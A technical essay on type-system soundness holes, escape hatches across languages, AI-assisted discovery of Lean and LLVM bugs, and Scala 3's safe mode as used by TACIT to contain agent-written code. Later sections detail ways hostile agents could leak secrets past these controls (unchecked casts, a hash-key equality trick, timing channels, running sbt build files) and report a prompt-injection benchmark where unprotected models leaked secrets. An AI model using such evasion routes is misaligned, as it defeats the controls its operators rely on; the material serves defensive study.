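Before 2016, researchers had proved several models of Java's type system sound without finding this bug. To keep the proofs manageable, they used core languages with only the features under study. An influential one, Featherweight Java, left out `null`, as did the later versions that added wildcards (the question marks above). As Tate explains in a comment on the article, the proofs were correct but did not describe Java. Amin and Tate found their examples by looking for the step in a soundness proof for Scala's core language that fails once `null` exists.

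Rust has a similar proof. *RustBelt* (Jung, Jourdan and colleagues, 2018) defines λRust, a core language with borrowing and lifetimes. It gives a machine-checked proof that a well-typed λRust program has no undefined behavior, provided that any library with unsafe code inside meets a condition derived from its interface. The paper leaves out traits and uses a simplified account of how threads share memory. It could not have covered all of Rust, because no formal description of the whole language existed. The work did uncover a previously unknown soundness bug in Rust. But issue 25860 was more than two years old when the paper was published, and it is still there, since the proof is about λRust and not the compiler that programmers run.

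The same limit applies to System Capybara, a core language for Scala's capabilities that was proved sound in July 2026 using the proof assistant Lean 4. A checked proof makes an error in the core rules unlikely. Scala's compiler could still implement those rules wrongly, or combine them with a feature that the core language lacks, as Java did with `null`. *Who watches the watchers* describes a related gap in lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct, but which had bugs outside what the proofs covered.

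### Careless authors and hostile ones

A careless programmer almost never runs into these bugs. The GHC attack requires a stub file and two modules that contradict each other, and the Rust attack requires a function with two unused parameters. In *Question about "formal soundness"*, a Rust forum thread, one participant reports never having worried about such holes because they are so unlikely to be triggered by accident. The thread also includes the view that the checks are meant to catch developers' mistakes, not to serve as a security boundary.

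According to Rust's plan, these bugs have rarely if ever affected production systems, but one of them is likely to become the basis of an exploit if they stay open. Tate argues that soundness depends on whether someone can write a program that triggers such a bug, and that the person to worry about is "the malicious programmer".

A hostile author can exploit the bugs above by copying complete programs from the trackers. A host can look for those programs, or for the features they need, but it can't do this for a bug that only the attacker knows. The skill and time needed to find such a bug used to be the host's main protection, but AI systems have made finding one much easier.

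### Bugs found with AI

The clearest evidence about type checkers comes from Lean, where a theorem is a type and a proof is a program of that type. The kernel, which checks proofs, is therefore a type checker. A soundness bug in it may let someone prove a false statement, from which any other statement follows. The kernel is also meant to be small enough to scrutinize, unlike GHC or the Rust compiler.

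Within a month in the summer of 2026, people used AI to find or exploit four soundness bugs in Lean. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). That bug was fairly mild because the attack required hostile code in the same process as the kernel, and such code could already bypass the kernel's checks more directly.

The second bug was worse. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which Lean's kernel accepted because it failed to check certain type parameters that do not affect a type's data. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes Lean's developers as saying that they pushed a fix within about an hour of the report. The attack worked even against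 comparator, the tool they recommend for checking dishonest proofs. An independent checker, nanoda, didn't have this bug, but Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) notes that Kumar could exploit an unrelated bug in nanoda with the same proof. The next release, described in Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), fixed three soundness bugs besides these two.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported another bug, found with the company's internal models. The kernel's equality test sometimes fails to recognize that two expressions are equal, which is safe. But to save time, the kernel also grouped expressions that had passed the test and treated all members of a group as equal, so the result of one test could depend on earlier tests. An OpenAI agent used this to produce two different proofs of a contradiction. Nanoda caught both proofs, but it missed an attack on the fourth bug, which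 was in the kernel's test for whether something is a logical statement. OpenAI's models also produced an exploit for that bug. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) lists the fixes for both bugs.

That release was still vulnerable to a flaw outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 marking a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct. The cause was an error in a low-level function for cutting up strings, which the security company found while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review.

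A guarantee can also fail after type checking if the compiler translates a correct program into wrong machine code. Ni and Li (2025), in *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing*, had language models write small pieces of C and combined them into test programs. They found 66 bugs in GCC and LLVM, almost half of them such mistranslations. This is relevant to Rust, whose compiler uses LLVM to produce machine code.

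The pace has since risen sharply. In *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, Lebar (2026) describes spending a few weeks in January on an AI-assisted program that tested LLVM with random code and found five bugs. In May, a similar effort took three days to find 40 programs that Nvidia's low-level compiler mistranslated, some probably because of the same bug. Lebar then asked Claude to run 50 agents at a time that only read LLVM's source. They reported a bug every four minutes in the part that generates code for AMD's graphics chips, and almost two a minute in the part for x86 processors. This cost more than $10,000 in a few hours, though Lebar's early tests of a newer model suggested that each serious bug might cost about a fifth as much to find.

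Those rates include unconfirmed reports. Lebar had examined only about 30 of the agents' findings, which were less severe on average than those from random testing, and some were wrong. However, one alarming finding was that LLVM could split an atomic store, a write to memory that other threads must never see half finished, into two ordinary ones. Safe Rust code that relies on such a write could then have a data race even though its types are correct. To take control of a host this way, an attacker would need a bug that the plugin's own code can trigger, and exploiting it would take further work.

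Defenders can run the same searches, and they benefit when the bugs are easy to fix. Lean's developers fixed the Collatz bug in an hour, and AMD had fixed five of Lebar's bugs by the time the article appeared. But issue 25860 has been public and unfixed for more than eleven years because fixing it requires rebuilding part of the compiler. When searches find more bugs of that kind, attackers can exploit them long before developers can fix them.

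## How many holes real languages have

The number of holes in a language can mean the number of kinds of escape hatch it offers, the share of its code that uses them, or the number of known soundness bugs still open. These numbers can differ widely for the same language. Pony's only real escape hatch is calling C, but one such call can void every guarantee. Rust puts nearly all its escape hatches behind the `unsafe` keyword. Most Rust libraries never use it, but many of them depend on libraries that do.

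A host that runs untrusted plugins needs all three numbers. It has to know the kinds of hatch to block them. It can use the share of code that uses them to estimate how many existing libraries its plugins would lose. An attacker can still try the open bugs after the host has blocked every hatch.

### Hatches and off switches by language

The table groups each language's main hatches by kind. The second column matters because a language whose types do not record effects has no effect guarantee, so its hatches can void only type safety and module boundaries.

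| Language | Types record effects or capabilities? | Main escape hatches | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haskell | Effects | Functions that hide effects or cast without a check; foreign imports with a false pure type; Template Haskell; newtype deriving and `coerce` | `-XSafe`, plus `-fpackage-trust` for libraries |
| Rust | No | Everything that needs `unsafe`, including raw memory, unchecked casts and foreign calls | `-F unsafe_code`, one crate at a time |
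| Java | No | Deep reflection; native code; `sun.misc.Unsafe`; agents; deserialization | A separate option for most of them |
| Scala 3 | Capabilities, as an experimental feature | Unchecked casts; reflection; the hatches of the Java platform | Safe mode |
| OCaml | No | `Obj.magic`, an unchecked cast; `external` declarations; `Marshal` | No general switch |
| Go | No | The `unsafe` package; C code; assembly code | `CGO_ENABLED=0`, for C only |
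| C# | No | Pointers in `unsafe` code; native calls; library functions for raw memory; reflection | `unsafe` code is off by default; the rest is not |
| Swift | No | Unsafe pointers and casts; C functions; opt-outs from concurrency checks | `-strict-memory-safety`, which warns |
| Koka | Effects | Functions that erase an effect; `extern` declarations | No general switch |
| Flix | Effects | Unchecked casts of types and effects; calls to Java | A security level for each dependency |
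| Pony | Capabilities | Calls to C | `--safe`, with a list of permitted packages |

The total number of entries is a poor way to rank the languages, because it depends on how one groups the features. Rust has one hatch if you count keywords and five if you count the operations in its introductory book. It has far more if you count the unsafe functions in its standard library, though researchers' counts of these differ. Cui, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Fearless Unsafe*, counted 438 public ones after removing duplicates, and 127 of those are 11 operations repeated for different types of number. Rao and colleagues counted 516. Cook, Delmas and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, put the number of unsafe functions anywhere in the library at about 7,500.

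The off switches also differ in how much they cover, and C#'s covers less than Rust's. A C# compiler rejects the keyword `unsafe` unless the project sets `AllowUnsafeBlocks`, but some hatches don't need the keyword. *Unsafe Impedance* (Barney and Neto, 2024) points out that C# code can allocate and free raw memory through the library class `Marshal` without it. The same class can write to an address that the caller supplies, and a program can also declare and call a C function without the keyword.

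Swift's option makes the compiler warn about each use of an unsafe feature unless the programmer marks it with `unsafe`. The marks help a reviewer find the risky lines in a colleague's code, but a host would have to reject marked uses as well as unmarked ones.

Go's ordinary build command has no option that forbids the `unsafe` package, but a Go file must import the package by name to use it, so a host can search for the import and refuse the file. The host must also refuse assembly files. Some hosting services have done something similar. *Breaking Type Safety in Go* (Costa, Mujahid and colleagues, 2020) reports projects that could not run in certain popular environments because they used `unsafe`.

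Koka and Flix matter more here because their types record effects. Koka's library function `unsafe-total` accepts an action with any effect and gives it a type that records none, much like `unsafePerformIO`. A host has to check plugins' imports and `extern` declarations to keep them from using it. Flix's package manager has the restriction built in. Whoever depends on a package can give it a security level that forbids unchecked casts and calls to Java, and the strictest level also forbids the `IO` effect. As with Safe Haskell's package trust, the person who runs the code makes this choice, and a hostile author cannot override it with a label.

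Barney and Neto propose ranking languages by "unsafe impedance", the difficulty a programmer has in writing unsafe code. They rate C# as having no impedance and Go, Java, Rust and Swift as having low impedance. They rate Python as high because its unsafe code usually comes from libraries compiled with other tools. They give no rubric for these ratings. Difficulty is also the wrong measure for a host with a hostile plugin, because the plugin's author will make the effort. The host benefits more from an escape hatch that is easy to use but impossible to disguise, such as Rust's `unsafe` keyword.

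### How much Haskell code is Safe

Terei and colleagues, who designed Safe Haskell, measured how much existing code its restrictions would exclude by trying to compile every package on Hackage. GHC inferred the label Safe for 3,985 modules, or 27.21%, and Unsafe for the other 10,660.

Most of those 10,660 modules probably contained nothing dangerous. A module loses the Safe label if it imports a single Unsafe module, and some common library modules were Unsafe because of one function. `Control.Monad.ST`, for example, exported `unsafeIOToST` along with its harmless contents. The designers had created safe and unsafe versions of such modules but kept the originals so that old code would still compile, and most programmers imported those.

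In a second test, they kept the language restrictions but let packages import anything. Of 1,546 packages, 1,278 compiled, or 82.66%. This figure counts packages and the earlier one counts modules, so one can't subtract them. It also says nothing about `unsafePerformIO`, which packages could still import. It measures how often programmers relied on the banned language features, and the 268 failures break down as follows:

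| Feature that caused the failure | Packages | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised Newtype Deriving | 146 | 54.48% |
| Template Haskell | 84 | 31.34% |
| Handwritten `Typeable` instances | 33 | 12.31% |
| Foreign imports without an `IO` type | 33 | 12.31% |

The rows add up to more than 268 because some packages failed for several reasons. Based on the totals, if safe code could use newtype deriving, between 122 and 150 packages would still have failed for another reason, so between 90% and 92% would have compiled. Terei and colleagues expected GHC's developers to lift the restriction on newtype deriving after fixing the type-safety bug, but it is still there.

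In GHC's `base` package, the designers had to label 59 modules Trustworthy, about two thirds of them. GHC inferred that 23 were Safe, and the designers split five and left three Unsafe. So even a program made entirely of Safe modules relied on human promises for most of its standard library. Jeltsch reduced that reliance slightly in May 2026 by relabeling five modules.

These measurements are 14 years old. One cause of failure, handwritten `Typeable` instances, has since disappeared. The designers also expected the share of Safe modules to rise as authors added labels, but the complaints from library authors suggest this happened less smoothly than the designers hoped.

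### How much Rust code uses unsafe

According to the Rust Foundation's *Unsafe Rust in the Wild*, Rust's public registry held about 145,000 crates in May 2024, of which about 127,000 contained significant code. Of those, 24,362 (19.11%) used the `unsafe` keyword, and 34.35% directly called a function in another crate that used it, though the function itself was not necessarily unsafe.

Earlier studies found higher shares. Evans, Campbell and Soffa (2020), in *Is Rust Used Safely by Software Developers?*, analyzed more than 85% of the valid crates then available and found the `unsafe` keyword in 29%. A study by Astrauskas and colleagues, cited in *Targeted Fuzzing for Unsafe Rust Code* (2025), found it in 21.3%. The studies chose their crates differently, so these numbers don't necessarily show a decline.

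Studies of Rust also differ on why programmers use `unsafe`. The Rust Foundation attributes most uses to calls into other languages, and says the crate with the most uses is a set of bindings for Windows. Evans and colleagues found that programmers mostly used the keyword to call unsafe functions, but only 22% of those functions belonged to external C libraries. Part of the difference may come from what each study counts. A large set of bindings can contain thousands of foreign calls, so a few such crates can dominate a count of individual uses.

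The registry has also nearly doubled since the Foundation's 2024 count. Datadog's *Third Party Projects* puts it at over 283,000 crates, so the 2024 percentages may not hold for the code people publish now.

The percentage of crates that use unsafe code also doesn't show how much each one contains, so a project with one unsafe line counts the same as one with thousands of unsafe blocks. Bun's AI-generated *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counts 13,365 unsafe blocks in the unreleased Rust version of Bun's JavaScript runtime. Developers had ported the code from Zig, which lacks Rust's ownership rules. The audit attributes two thirds of the blocks to performance, the port itself and calls to foreign code, and concludes that developers could remove most of them.

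### Go's unsafe package and Java's Unsafe class

In Go, Costa and colleagues (2020) found that 24% of 2,438 popular projects used the `unsafe` package as of October 2019. In *Uncovering the Hidden Dangers* (2020), Lauinger, Baumgärtner and colleagues found unsafe code in 38% of the 343 projects they could analyze among the 500 with the most stars on GitHub. Their projects were more popular on average than Costa's, and their definition of unsafe code was broader because it included `uintptr`, an integer type that can hold a memory address but is not part of the `unsafe` package.

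Costa and colleagues examined one file from each project in a random sample and found that 45.7% of `unsafe` uses were for working with the operating system or C code, while 23.6% were for speed. Lauinger and colleagues sampled 1,000 pieces of application code from ten projects with especially heavy use, together with their dependencies. In that sample, 58% of uses were for speed and 28% were for converting data to and from bytes. The results can both be right because many projects need a few unsafe lines to call the operating system, while a few use `unsafe` hundreds of times to avoid copying data.

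Both teams also found mistakes. In Costa and colleagues' study, at least 6.6% of the projects that used `unsafe` made a particular error with memory addresses. Go's garbage collector does not treat a `uintptr` as a reference, so if a program stores an address in one and discards the original pointer, the collector may free the memory before the program uses the address again. The error depends on when the collector runs, so tests are unlikely to reveal it. Lauinger and colleagues submitted fixes for more than 60 potentially dangerous uses, and built an attack that gained control of a command shell through a deliberately vulnerable program.

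Lauinger and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Mastrangelo and colleagues in which 25% of the Java code packages depended on `sun.misc.Unsafe`. The JDK's developers began to restrict the class after that, so the figure describes the problem they faced rather than Java today.

### How unsafe code spreads through dependencies

The share of code that uses a hatch directly says little about a whole program. In Lauinger and colleagues' study, only 5.46% of the packages that projects imported contained unsafe code, but 91% of projects had unsafe code in at least one dependency outside the standard library. Simple arithmetic explains most of this. If each package has an independent chance *p* of containing unsafe code, the chance that a project with *n* packages has some is

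1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* at 5.46%, the chance that at least one package uses an escape hatch is 43% for 10 packages and 94% for 50. Real packages are not independent, because many projects share the same libraries. Evans and colleagues found `unsafe` in around 60% of the most downloaded Rust crates, about twice the share for crates in general.

They traced this spread through individual function calls. They call a function "possibly unsafe" if it meets any of three conditions:

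- Its declaration says `unsafe`.
- It contains an unsafe block.
- It calls another function that is possibly unsafe.

The last condition makes the definition recursive, so one unsafe block can affect a long chain of callers. It is also hard to apply, because a program may decide only at run time which function to call. In an example from Evans and colleagues, a function calls a method that two libraries implement, one safely and the other by changing a global variable inside an unsafe block. A cautious analysis has to assume that the function calls the unsafe version. Evans and colleagues ran both a cautious and an optimistic analysis, and concluded that more than half of Rust's libraries could not be fully checked by the compiler.

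That conclusion is correct, but it does not mean half of Rust's libraries are dangerous, because callers lose no guarantees when a dependency wraps its unsafe code soundly. The figure measures how often a program's safety depends on a programmer's care as well as on the compiler. In the Go projects, unsafe packages were on average about three steps down the dependency tree, where the application's developers had probably never looked.

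A host can use the same figures to estimate how many crates a ban would exclude. If it bans hatches only in a plugin's own code, about 80% of Rust crates already comply, by the 2024 figure. If it extends the ban to every dependency, it may exclude half of all crates or more. This is why practical designs, such as Safe Haskell and Tock, ban hatches in untrusted code and let the host choose which libraries to trust.

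### Unsound wrappers

Trusting a library is risky if its wrapper is wrong. In *UnsafeChecker*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that tracks what owns each piece of memory, whether it is still valid and how the program lays it out. They scanned crates in the public registry and reported 114 previously unknown bugs in 83 of them. Maintainers have confirmed 45 and fixed 27. In a separate test on known vulnerabilities, only about half the tool's warnings were correct, so the 45 confirmed bugs are a more reliable count than the 114 reported.

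One of their examples, slightly shortened, comes from a library for inspecting running programs:

```rust
fn copy_struct<T>(&self, address: usize) -> Result<T, Error> {
    let mut data = vec![0; size_of::<T>()];
    self.read(address, &mut data)?;
    Ok(unsafe { ptr::read(data.as_ptr() as *const T) })
}
```

The function copies bytes from memory and returns them as a value of whatever type `T` the caller names. If `T` contains a string, the copy includes the address of the string's text. The original and the copy then both own the same memory, and the program frees it twice. Callers can cause this without writing `unsafe`.

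For a host that relies on capabilities, `copy_struct` is worse than a crash because a plugin could use it to forge a permit. Suppose a `FolderPermit` contains only a folder name. A plugin could create the string `/data/payroll`, pass its address to `copy_struct`, and get back a `FolderPermit` for that folder. The plugin would still pass `forbid(unsafe_code)` because all the unsafe code is in the library.

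AI agents have begun to find such errors too. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) describes an agent's audit of 19 crates and the Linux kernel's Rust interfaces. The agent's confirmed findings included nine violations of Rust's rules about overlapping references, in programs that Miri could not run because they also execute C code.

Cui and colleagues examined 419 Rust entries in the public CVE database up to January 2024 and traced 198 to misused unsafe code, mostly calls to the standard library's unsafe functions. *Surveying the Rust Verification Landscape* (2024) cites a study of 186 Rust vulnerabilities in which undefined behavior always involved unsafe code. Programmers who mean no harm are thus far more likely to suffer from a bad wrapper than from a compiler flaw, but a hostile author can exploit whichever is available.

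### Bug trackers as a measure

Rust's developers use the label `I-unsound` for flaws that let safe code cause undefined behavior. Cook and colleagues, who consulted the label in March 2026, write that developers had reported over 74 soundness bugs in the previous three years. That count includes bugs since fixed. The label covers both the compiler and the standard library. A library bug may need a one-line correction, while the fix for issue 25860 has had to wait for a new part of the compiler.

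Rust's plan to fix every known soundness bug in the type system refers readers to a tracking board and gives no total. The number of open issues doesn't show how much work is left. Several issues share the cause of issue 25860, and one repair should close most of them. The fix for another bug, which arises when a programmer's implementation of a trait overlaps with one built into the compiler, still has to be designed.

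Soundness holes are even harder to count in GHC. Its issue tracker has 297 labels, including "Safe Haskell", "roles" and "runtime crash", but none called "soundness", so anyone who wants a total would have to read the issues under many labels and judge each one. In the 2021 discussion about removing Safe Haskell from GHC, one participant named two ways to subvert the type system, issues 9562 and 19287, and asked whether anyone kept a list.

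Security advisories don't give a reliable count of holes either. RustSec's *Advisories with keyword 'soundness-hole'* lists three crates, all added on 5 May 2025, that break memory or type safety from safe Rust, but not all of them exploit compiler bugs. `cve-rs` exploits issue 25860, but `totally-safe-transmute` writes to Linux's special memory file, and Rust's developers consider such writes out of scope.

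A tracker's total also rises when people search harder, so a language with few users and no reported bugs may be less sound than Rust. A host running a hostile plugin is little safer with one exploitable bug than with 70, since an attacker needs only one. When issue 9562 had been open for a year, GHC developer Adam Gundry wrote in *A process for reporting security-sensitive issues* that it was unreasonable for a system's security to depend on GHC having no soundness bugs, particularly because people use GHC to develop experimental type features.

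### The standard library rules out zero

Every Go program includes Go's runtime, which uses `unsafe`. Lauinger and colleagues left the runtime out of their count because they assumed experts had audited it well. If they had included it, the share of projects that rely on unsafe code would have been 100% instead of 91%. Leaving it out is a sensible way to compare projects, but a project with a score of zero still depends on the runtime's unsafe code.

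Of the 34,000 functions in Rust's standard library, 7,500 are unsafe and about 3,000 more are safe functions that use unsafe code internally. Together they make up nearly a third of the library's functions. Some part of every language has to obtain memory, call the operating system and run machine instructions, and no type checker can confirm from the program alone that these steps are correct. A language can move them out of its libraries and into its compiler or runtime, where a search for `unsafe` will not find them. For example, Haskell's runtime implements lazy evaluation by computing a value the first time it is needed, then overwriting the stored computation with the result. Terei and colleagues note that this hidden change to memory is no less dangerous in the runtime than it would be elsewhere.

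The number of such functions that nobody has proved correct can fall toward zero. Since November 2024, the Rust Foundation has run a contest with cash rewards for proofs about the standard library. Contributors wrote 725 proof tests by hand in 16 months, but then progress leveled off, so the organizers built a tool that generates the tests. Each test calls a function with symbolic inputs, which stand for all possible values at once, and a checker explores every path the function could take.

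The tool produced 16,748 tests, of which 11,970 passed. But 10,194 of the passing tests were for functions that contain no unsafe code. The rest covered 806 unsafe functions (about a tenth of the total) and 970 safe functions with unsafe code inside (about a third). A failed test does not necessarily mean a bug, since the checker may have run out of time or encountered an unsupported feature. A passed test does not rule out data races or violations of the rules about overlapping references, because this checker does not look for them.

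## Scala's safe mode for code written by agents

In 2026, Scala 3 gained an experimental safe mode, a subset of the language that programmers turn on with `import language.experimental.safe`. Mazur presents it in *Scala 3.8.3 is now available!* as meant for agent-generated or otherwise untrusted code. Like Safe Haskell, it makes the compiler reject known escape hatches, but the types it protects record capabilities instead of effects. Odersky and colleagues built TACIT, a system that runs agents' code in safe mode, and tested whether agents could leak secrets through it.

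### How capture checking works

Scala's capture checker adds to each type a list of the capabilities that a value of that type may hold. Suppose `f` is a capability for one file:

```scala
val length = (s: String) => s.length     // String -> Int
val save   = (s: String) => f.write(s)   // String ->{f} Unit
```

The comments show the types the compiler infers. `length` holds no capabilities, so its type has a plain arrow, which marks a pure function. `save` uses `f`, so its type lists `f`. `Unit` means it returns no useful value. The compiler accepts a function whose type lists fewer capabilities where the program allows more, but not the reverse, so a library can require a pure function.

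TACIT uses this to protect secrets. When an agent reads a secret file, it gets the contents in a wrapper:

```scala
trait Classified[+T]:
  def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

The agent can transform the secret by passing a function to `map`, but the function must be pure and the result stays wrapped. In one benchmark run, an agent tried to print a GitHub key from inside `map`. Printing in TACIT requires a capability, so the compiler rejected the function with a message that the capability "cannot flow into capture set {}".

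The checker also limits how long code can keep a capability. TACIT's `requestFileSystem` function gives the agent access to a folder for one block of code, and the type of the block's result cannot refer to that access. Another agent tried to return a list of file handles from such a block, and the compiler rejected that too.

All of this depends on the lists being complete, and a cast can remove an entry:

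```scala
val hidden = save.asInstanceOf[String -> Unit]
secret.map(hidden)
```

`hidden` still writes to the file, but its type no longer mentions `f`, so `map` accepts it. The secret ends up in an ordinary file that the agent can read.

### The six restrictions

Scala's *Safe Mode*, the official reference page, gives six restrictions. The table pairs each with what code could do without it.

| Restriction | What code could otherwise do |
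|---|---|
| No unchecked casts or pattern matches | Give a value a type that omits a capability it holds |
| No features from the `caps.unsafe` module | Tell the checker to ignore what a variable holds |
| No `@unchecked` annotations | Silence the compiler where it cannot verify a type |
| No run-time reflection | Call methods by name, so that the types do not show which capabilities the call uses |
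| Capture checking always on, including for changes to memory | Switch the checker off, or change shared data from a "pure" function |
| Global objects only if they are themselves safe | Use ambient authority, such as Java's file functions |

Odersky and colleagues also include explicit nulls, the setting that blocks the easiest form of Amin and Tate's attack.

The restriction on global objects matters because Scala programs can normally call the whole Java library, so the compiler keeps a list of permitted library code. According to the Scala project, the list includes the `scala` package, except for its global print functions, and a few Java classes such as `String` and the number types. It also includes Java's `Class`, but not its reflection methods.

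If the developers leave something harmless off this list, agents just can't use it. *github scala/scala3 3.9.0-RC1*, a compiler changelog, records that two common exception types were added later. Leaving an unsafe feature off the list of banned language features is worse, as in Safe Haskell, because code can then use that feature.

The library restriction applies only to global classes and objects. If a host passes an object to the agent's code as a parameter, the agent can call any method the object exposes, whether or not its module is safe. The host therefore has to watch for methods like Java's `getParentFile`.

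### What @assumeSafe asks of a wrapper's author

Safe code could do very little if it could call only other safe code. Library authors can therefore mark a trusted wrapper with `@assumeSafe`. Like Safe Haskell's Trustworthy label, this is a promise that the compiler does not check. Scala illustrates it with a memo cache, which looks like this with the names changed:

```scala
@assumeSafe
class Memoized[In, Out](compute: In -> Out):
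  @untrackedCaptures
  private val answers = HashMap[In, Out]()
  def apply(input: In) =
    answers.getOrElseUpdate(input, compute(input))
```

`@untrackedCaptures` comes from `caps.unsafe` and hides the mutable table from the checker. The author has to verify that the table holds only results of earlier calls and that `compute` always gives the same answer for the same input. The plain arrow in `In -> Out` helps with the second requirement by stopping callers from supplying a function that reads a file or the clock.

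These two conditions are not enough if the caller is hostile. The caller also chooses the type of the keys, and a hash table relies on the keys' own definition of equality. An agent could write:

```scala
class Key(val text: String):
  override def equals(other: Any) = true
  override def hashCode = 0

val memo = Memoized[Key, String](key => key.text)
secret.map(s => memo(Key(s)))
memo(Key(""))   // returns the secret as a plain String
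```

The call inside `map` stores the secret as the answer for one key. All `Key` values count as equal, so the last line finds that stored answer and returns it outside the wrapper. Both functions have pure types and the code uses no banned feature, so safe mode should accept it under the documented rules. TACIT's published interface contains no such cache, so the flaw is in the example, not in TACIT. The example does show that the author has to prove that safe code cannot observe the hidden effect, whatever types and functions that code supplies. Accepting only strings as keys would prevent this attack.

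Scala also gives the example of a mail function that asks the user first. Slightly adapted, it is:

```scala
@assumeSafe
object CheckedMailer:
  def sendMail(email: Email) =
    if userPrompt(s"OK to send this?\n\n$email") then
      Mailer.send(email)
```

Safe code cannot call `Mailer` directly. The developer of `CheckedMailer` must ensure that no email goes out without the user's agreement and that the user sees what the program will send. The prompt displays the text that the `Email` object produces for itself. If agents can subclass `Email`, they can make it display a harmless message and send a different one, so the developer should prevent subclassing. Even a correct prompt depends on the user reading it, and Odersky and colleagues note that people who must approve many actions tend to stop paying attention.

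Another annotation, `@rejectSafe`, hides individual members of a module that is otherwise assumed safe. An author can use it to let agents call most of a class's methods but not a dangerous one.

Safe code may not use `@assumeSafe` itself. VirtusLab, a company that helps maintain Scala, points out that an agent could otherwise vouch for its own code. The developers closed this gap in a separate change, which *github scala/scala3 3.8.3* lists as "Disallow @assumeSafe under safe mode". A hostile author can still put the annotation in a library compiled outside safe mode, so the host must choose the libraries.

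### Exceptions and timing

Safe mode allows code to throw exceptions, so a function passed to `map` could throw one whose message contains the secret. The developers decided against tracking exceptions in types because almost any code can cause one, for example by dividing by zero or running out of memory. Instead, trusted code can run an untrusted function inside `Try`, a standard class that turns an exception into an ordinary value, and then wrap that value in `Classified`. TACIT has to do this within `map`, because if the host wrapped only the agent's whole program, the agent's code could catch the exception and read the message.

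The compiler also treats exception classes as pure, so an exception cannot carry a capability out in one of its fields. `Try` also covers early returns, loop breaks and resumed continuations, because Scala 3 ultimately represents them all as exceptions.

Hiding exceptions can confuse honest agents. One set of TACIT tests included a warning to agents never to throw an exception inside `map`, because the code would appear to succeed but the user would see an empty result.

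Safe mode doesn't prevent leaks through timing. A pure function can run for a second if the first bit of a secret is 1 and return immediately if it is 0, so an agent that measures the delay learns the bit. Odersky and colleagues exclude such channels from their goals and describe the leak of a single bit. But an agent allowed to submit many programs can learn a different bit from each, so 128 programs would reveal a 128-bit key.

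### TACIT and its threat model

TACIT stands for "Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types". It is a server that agents connect to through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving agents tools. An agent can keep its existing software, but it acts by submitting short Scala programs:

1. TACIT checks the program and compiles it with capture checking in safe mode.
2. If the compiler finds an error, the agent receives the message and can try again.
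3. Otherwise TACIT runs the program and returns the output. The program can access files, the network and other programs only through TACIT's library.

Odersky and colleagues trust the Scala compiler, the library, the system that runs the compiled code, and optionally a second language model that runs locally. They do not trust the cloud-hosted model that powers the agent, and allow that it may be cooperating fully with an attacker. They also distrust all the code it writes and everything it reads, since a web page or file may contain a prompt injection, planted text meant to give the agent new instructions. TACIT doesn't stop such text from influencing the model, but any program the model then writes has to pass the same checks.

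TACIT is mainly designed to prevent a leak that an ordinary sandbox would miss. Suppose an agent may read a confidential contract and send text to the cloud model. Each step is permitted, but sending the contract's text to the cloud model leaks it. `Classified` wraps the contract so that its text never enters the agent's conversation. The agent can ask the local model for a summary, which also comes back wrapped. If the agent prints the summary, the user sees the real text through a separate channel, while the agent sees only `Classified(****)`. The wrapper stays on in later turns.

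This protection depends on the setup. The documentation in lampepfl's *TACIT* repository advises users to disable the agent's built-in file, command and web tools, because an agent that keeps them can bypass TACIT altogether.

In March 2026, according to the same documentation, TACIT didn't yet use the compiler's safe mode. Capture checking was on, but a separate program enforced the other restrictions by searching the agent's code for forbidden patterns. Such searches are easy to get wrong. One sample pattern matches the text `java.sql` but misses the equivalent import `java.{sql as db}`. Glama's *TACIT*, a copy of newer documentation, shows that by October the compiler's safe mode was on by default alongside the pattern search.

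The newer version also lets whoever runs TACIT limit what agents may request. An agent's code names a folder when it calls `requestFileSystem`, and the March documentation listed no setting to restrict that choice, other than marking some paths as secret. Now the folder must be inside a permitted area, which defaults to the folder where the server started.

`Classified` protects secrets from being read but not from being overwritten. An agent can wrap any text in `Classified` and write it to a secret file, including the file that lists who may log in to the machine. Glama therefore recommends turning off such writes where agents don't need them.

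### Commands that run unrestricted code

Safe mode doesn't cover other programs that an agent launches. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend allowing only specific safe commands, such as `git diff` and `sbt`, and adding a sandbox where security is critical.

`sbt`, a build tool for Scala, is a poor choice of command to permit if the agent may be hostile, because it compiles and runs the ordinary Scala code in its build files without safe mode. An agent that can edit the project and run `sbt` can write a build file that reads the secret folder and sends the contents anywhere. Glama's sample configuration permits `sbt`, `scala`, `java`, `javac` and `make`, most of which can also run code the agent has written. With that configuration, the types no longer protect the secrets, so an operating-system sandbox has to protect them instead.

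### Attempts to make agents leak secrets

To test TACIT, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a sample software project with a folder of API keys, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials. Some injections were notes in the code, while others were disguised as system messages or included ready-made Scala code to read the secrets. In another 11 trials, the user was the attacker, asking for secrets outright in five and using a pretext in six, such as claiming to be an administrator who urgently had to replace passwords.

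Each of two models was run on all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets wrapped in `Classified` and once with them as plain text. The table shows the percentage of trials in which no secret appeared in the agent's output.

| Model | Trials | Wrapped | Plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 with injections | 100% | 100% |
| | 11 with a malicious user | 100% | 81.8% |
| | All 131 | 100% | 98.5% |
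| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 with injections | 100% | 97.5% |
| | 11 with a malicious user | 100% | 27.3% |
| | All 131 | 100% | 91.6% |

The totals understate how vulnerable the unprotected agents were, because most trials used injections that both models usually resisted. When the user was malicious, MiniMax leaked secrets in 8 of 11 trials.

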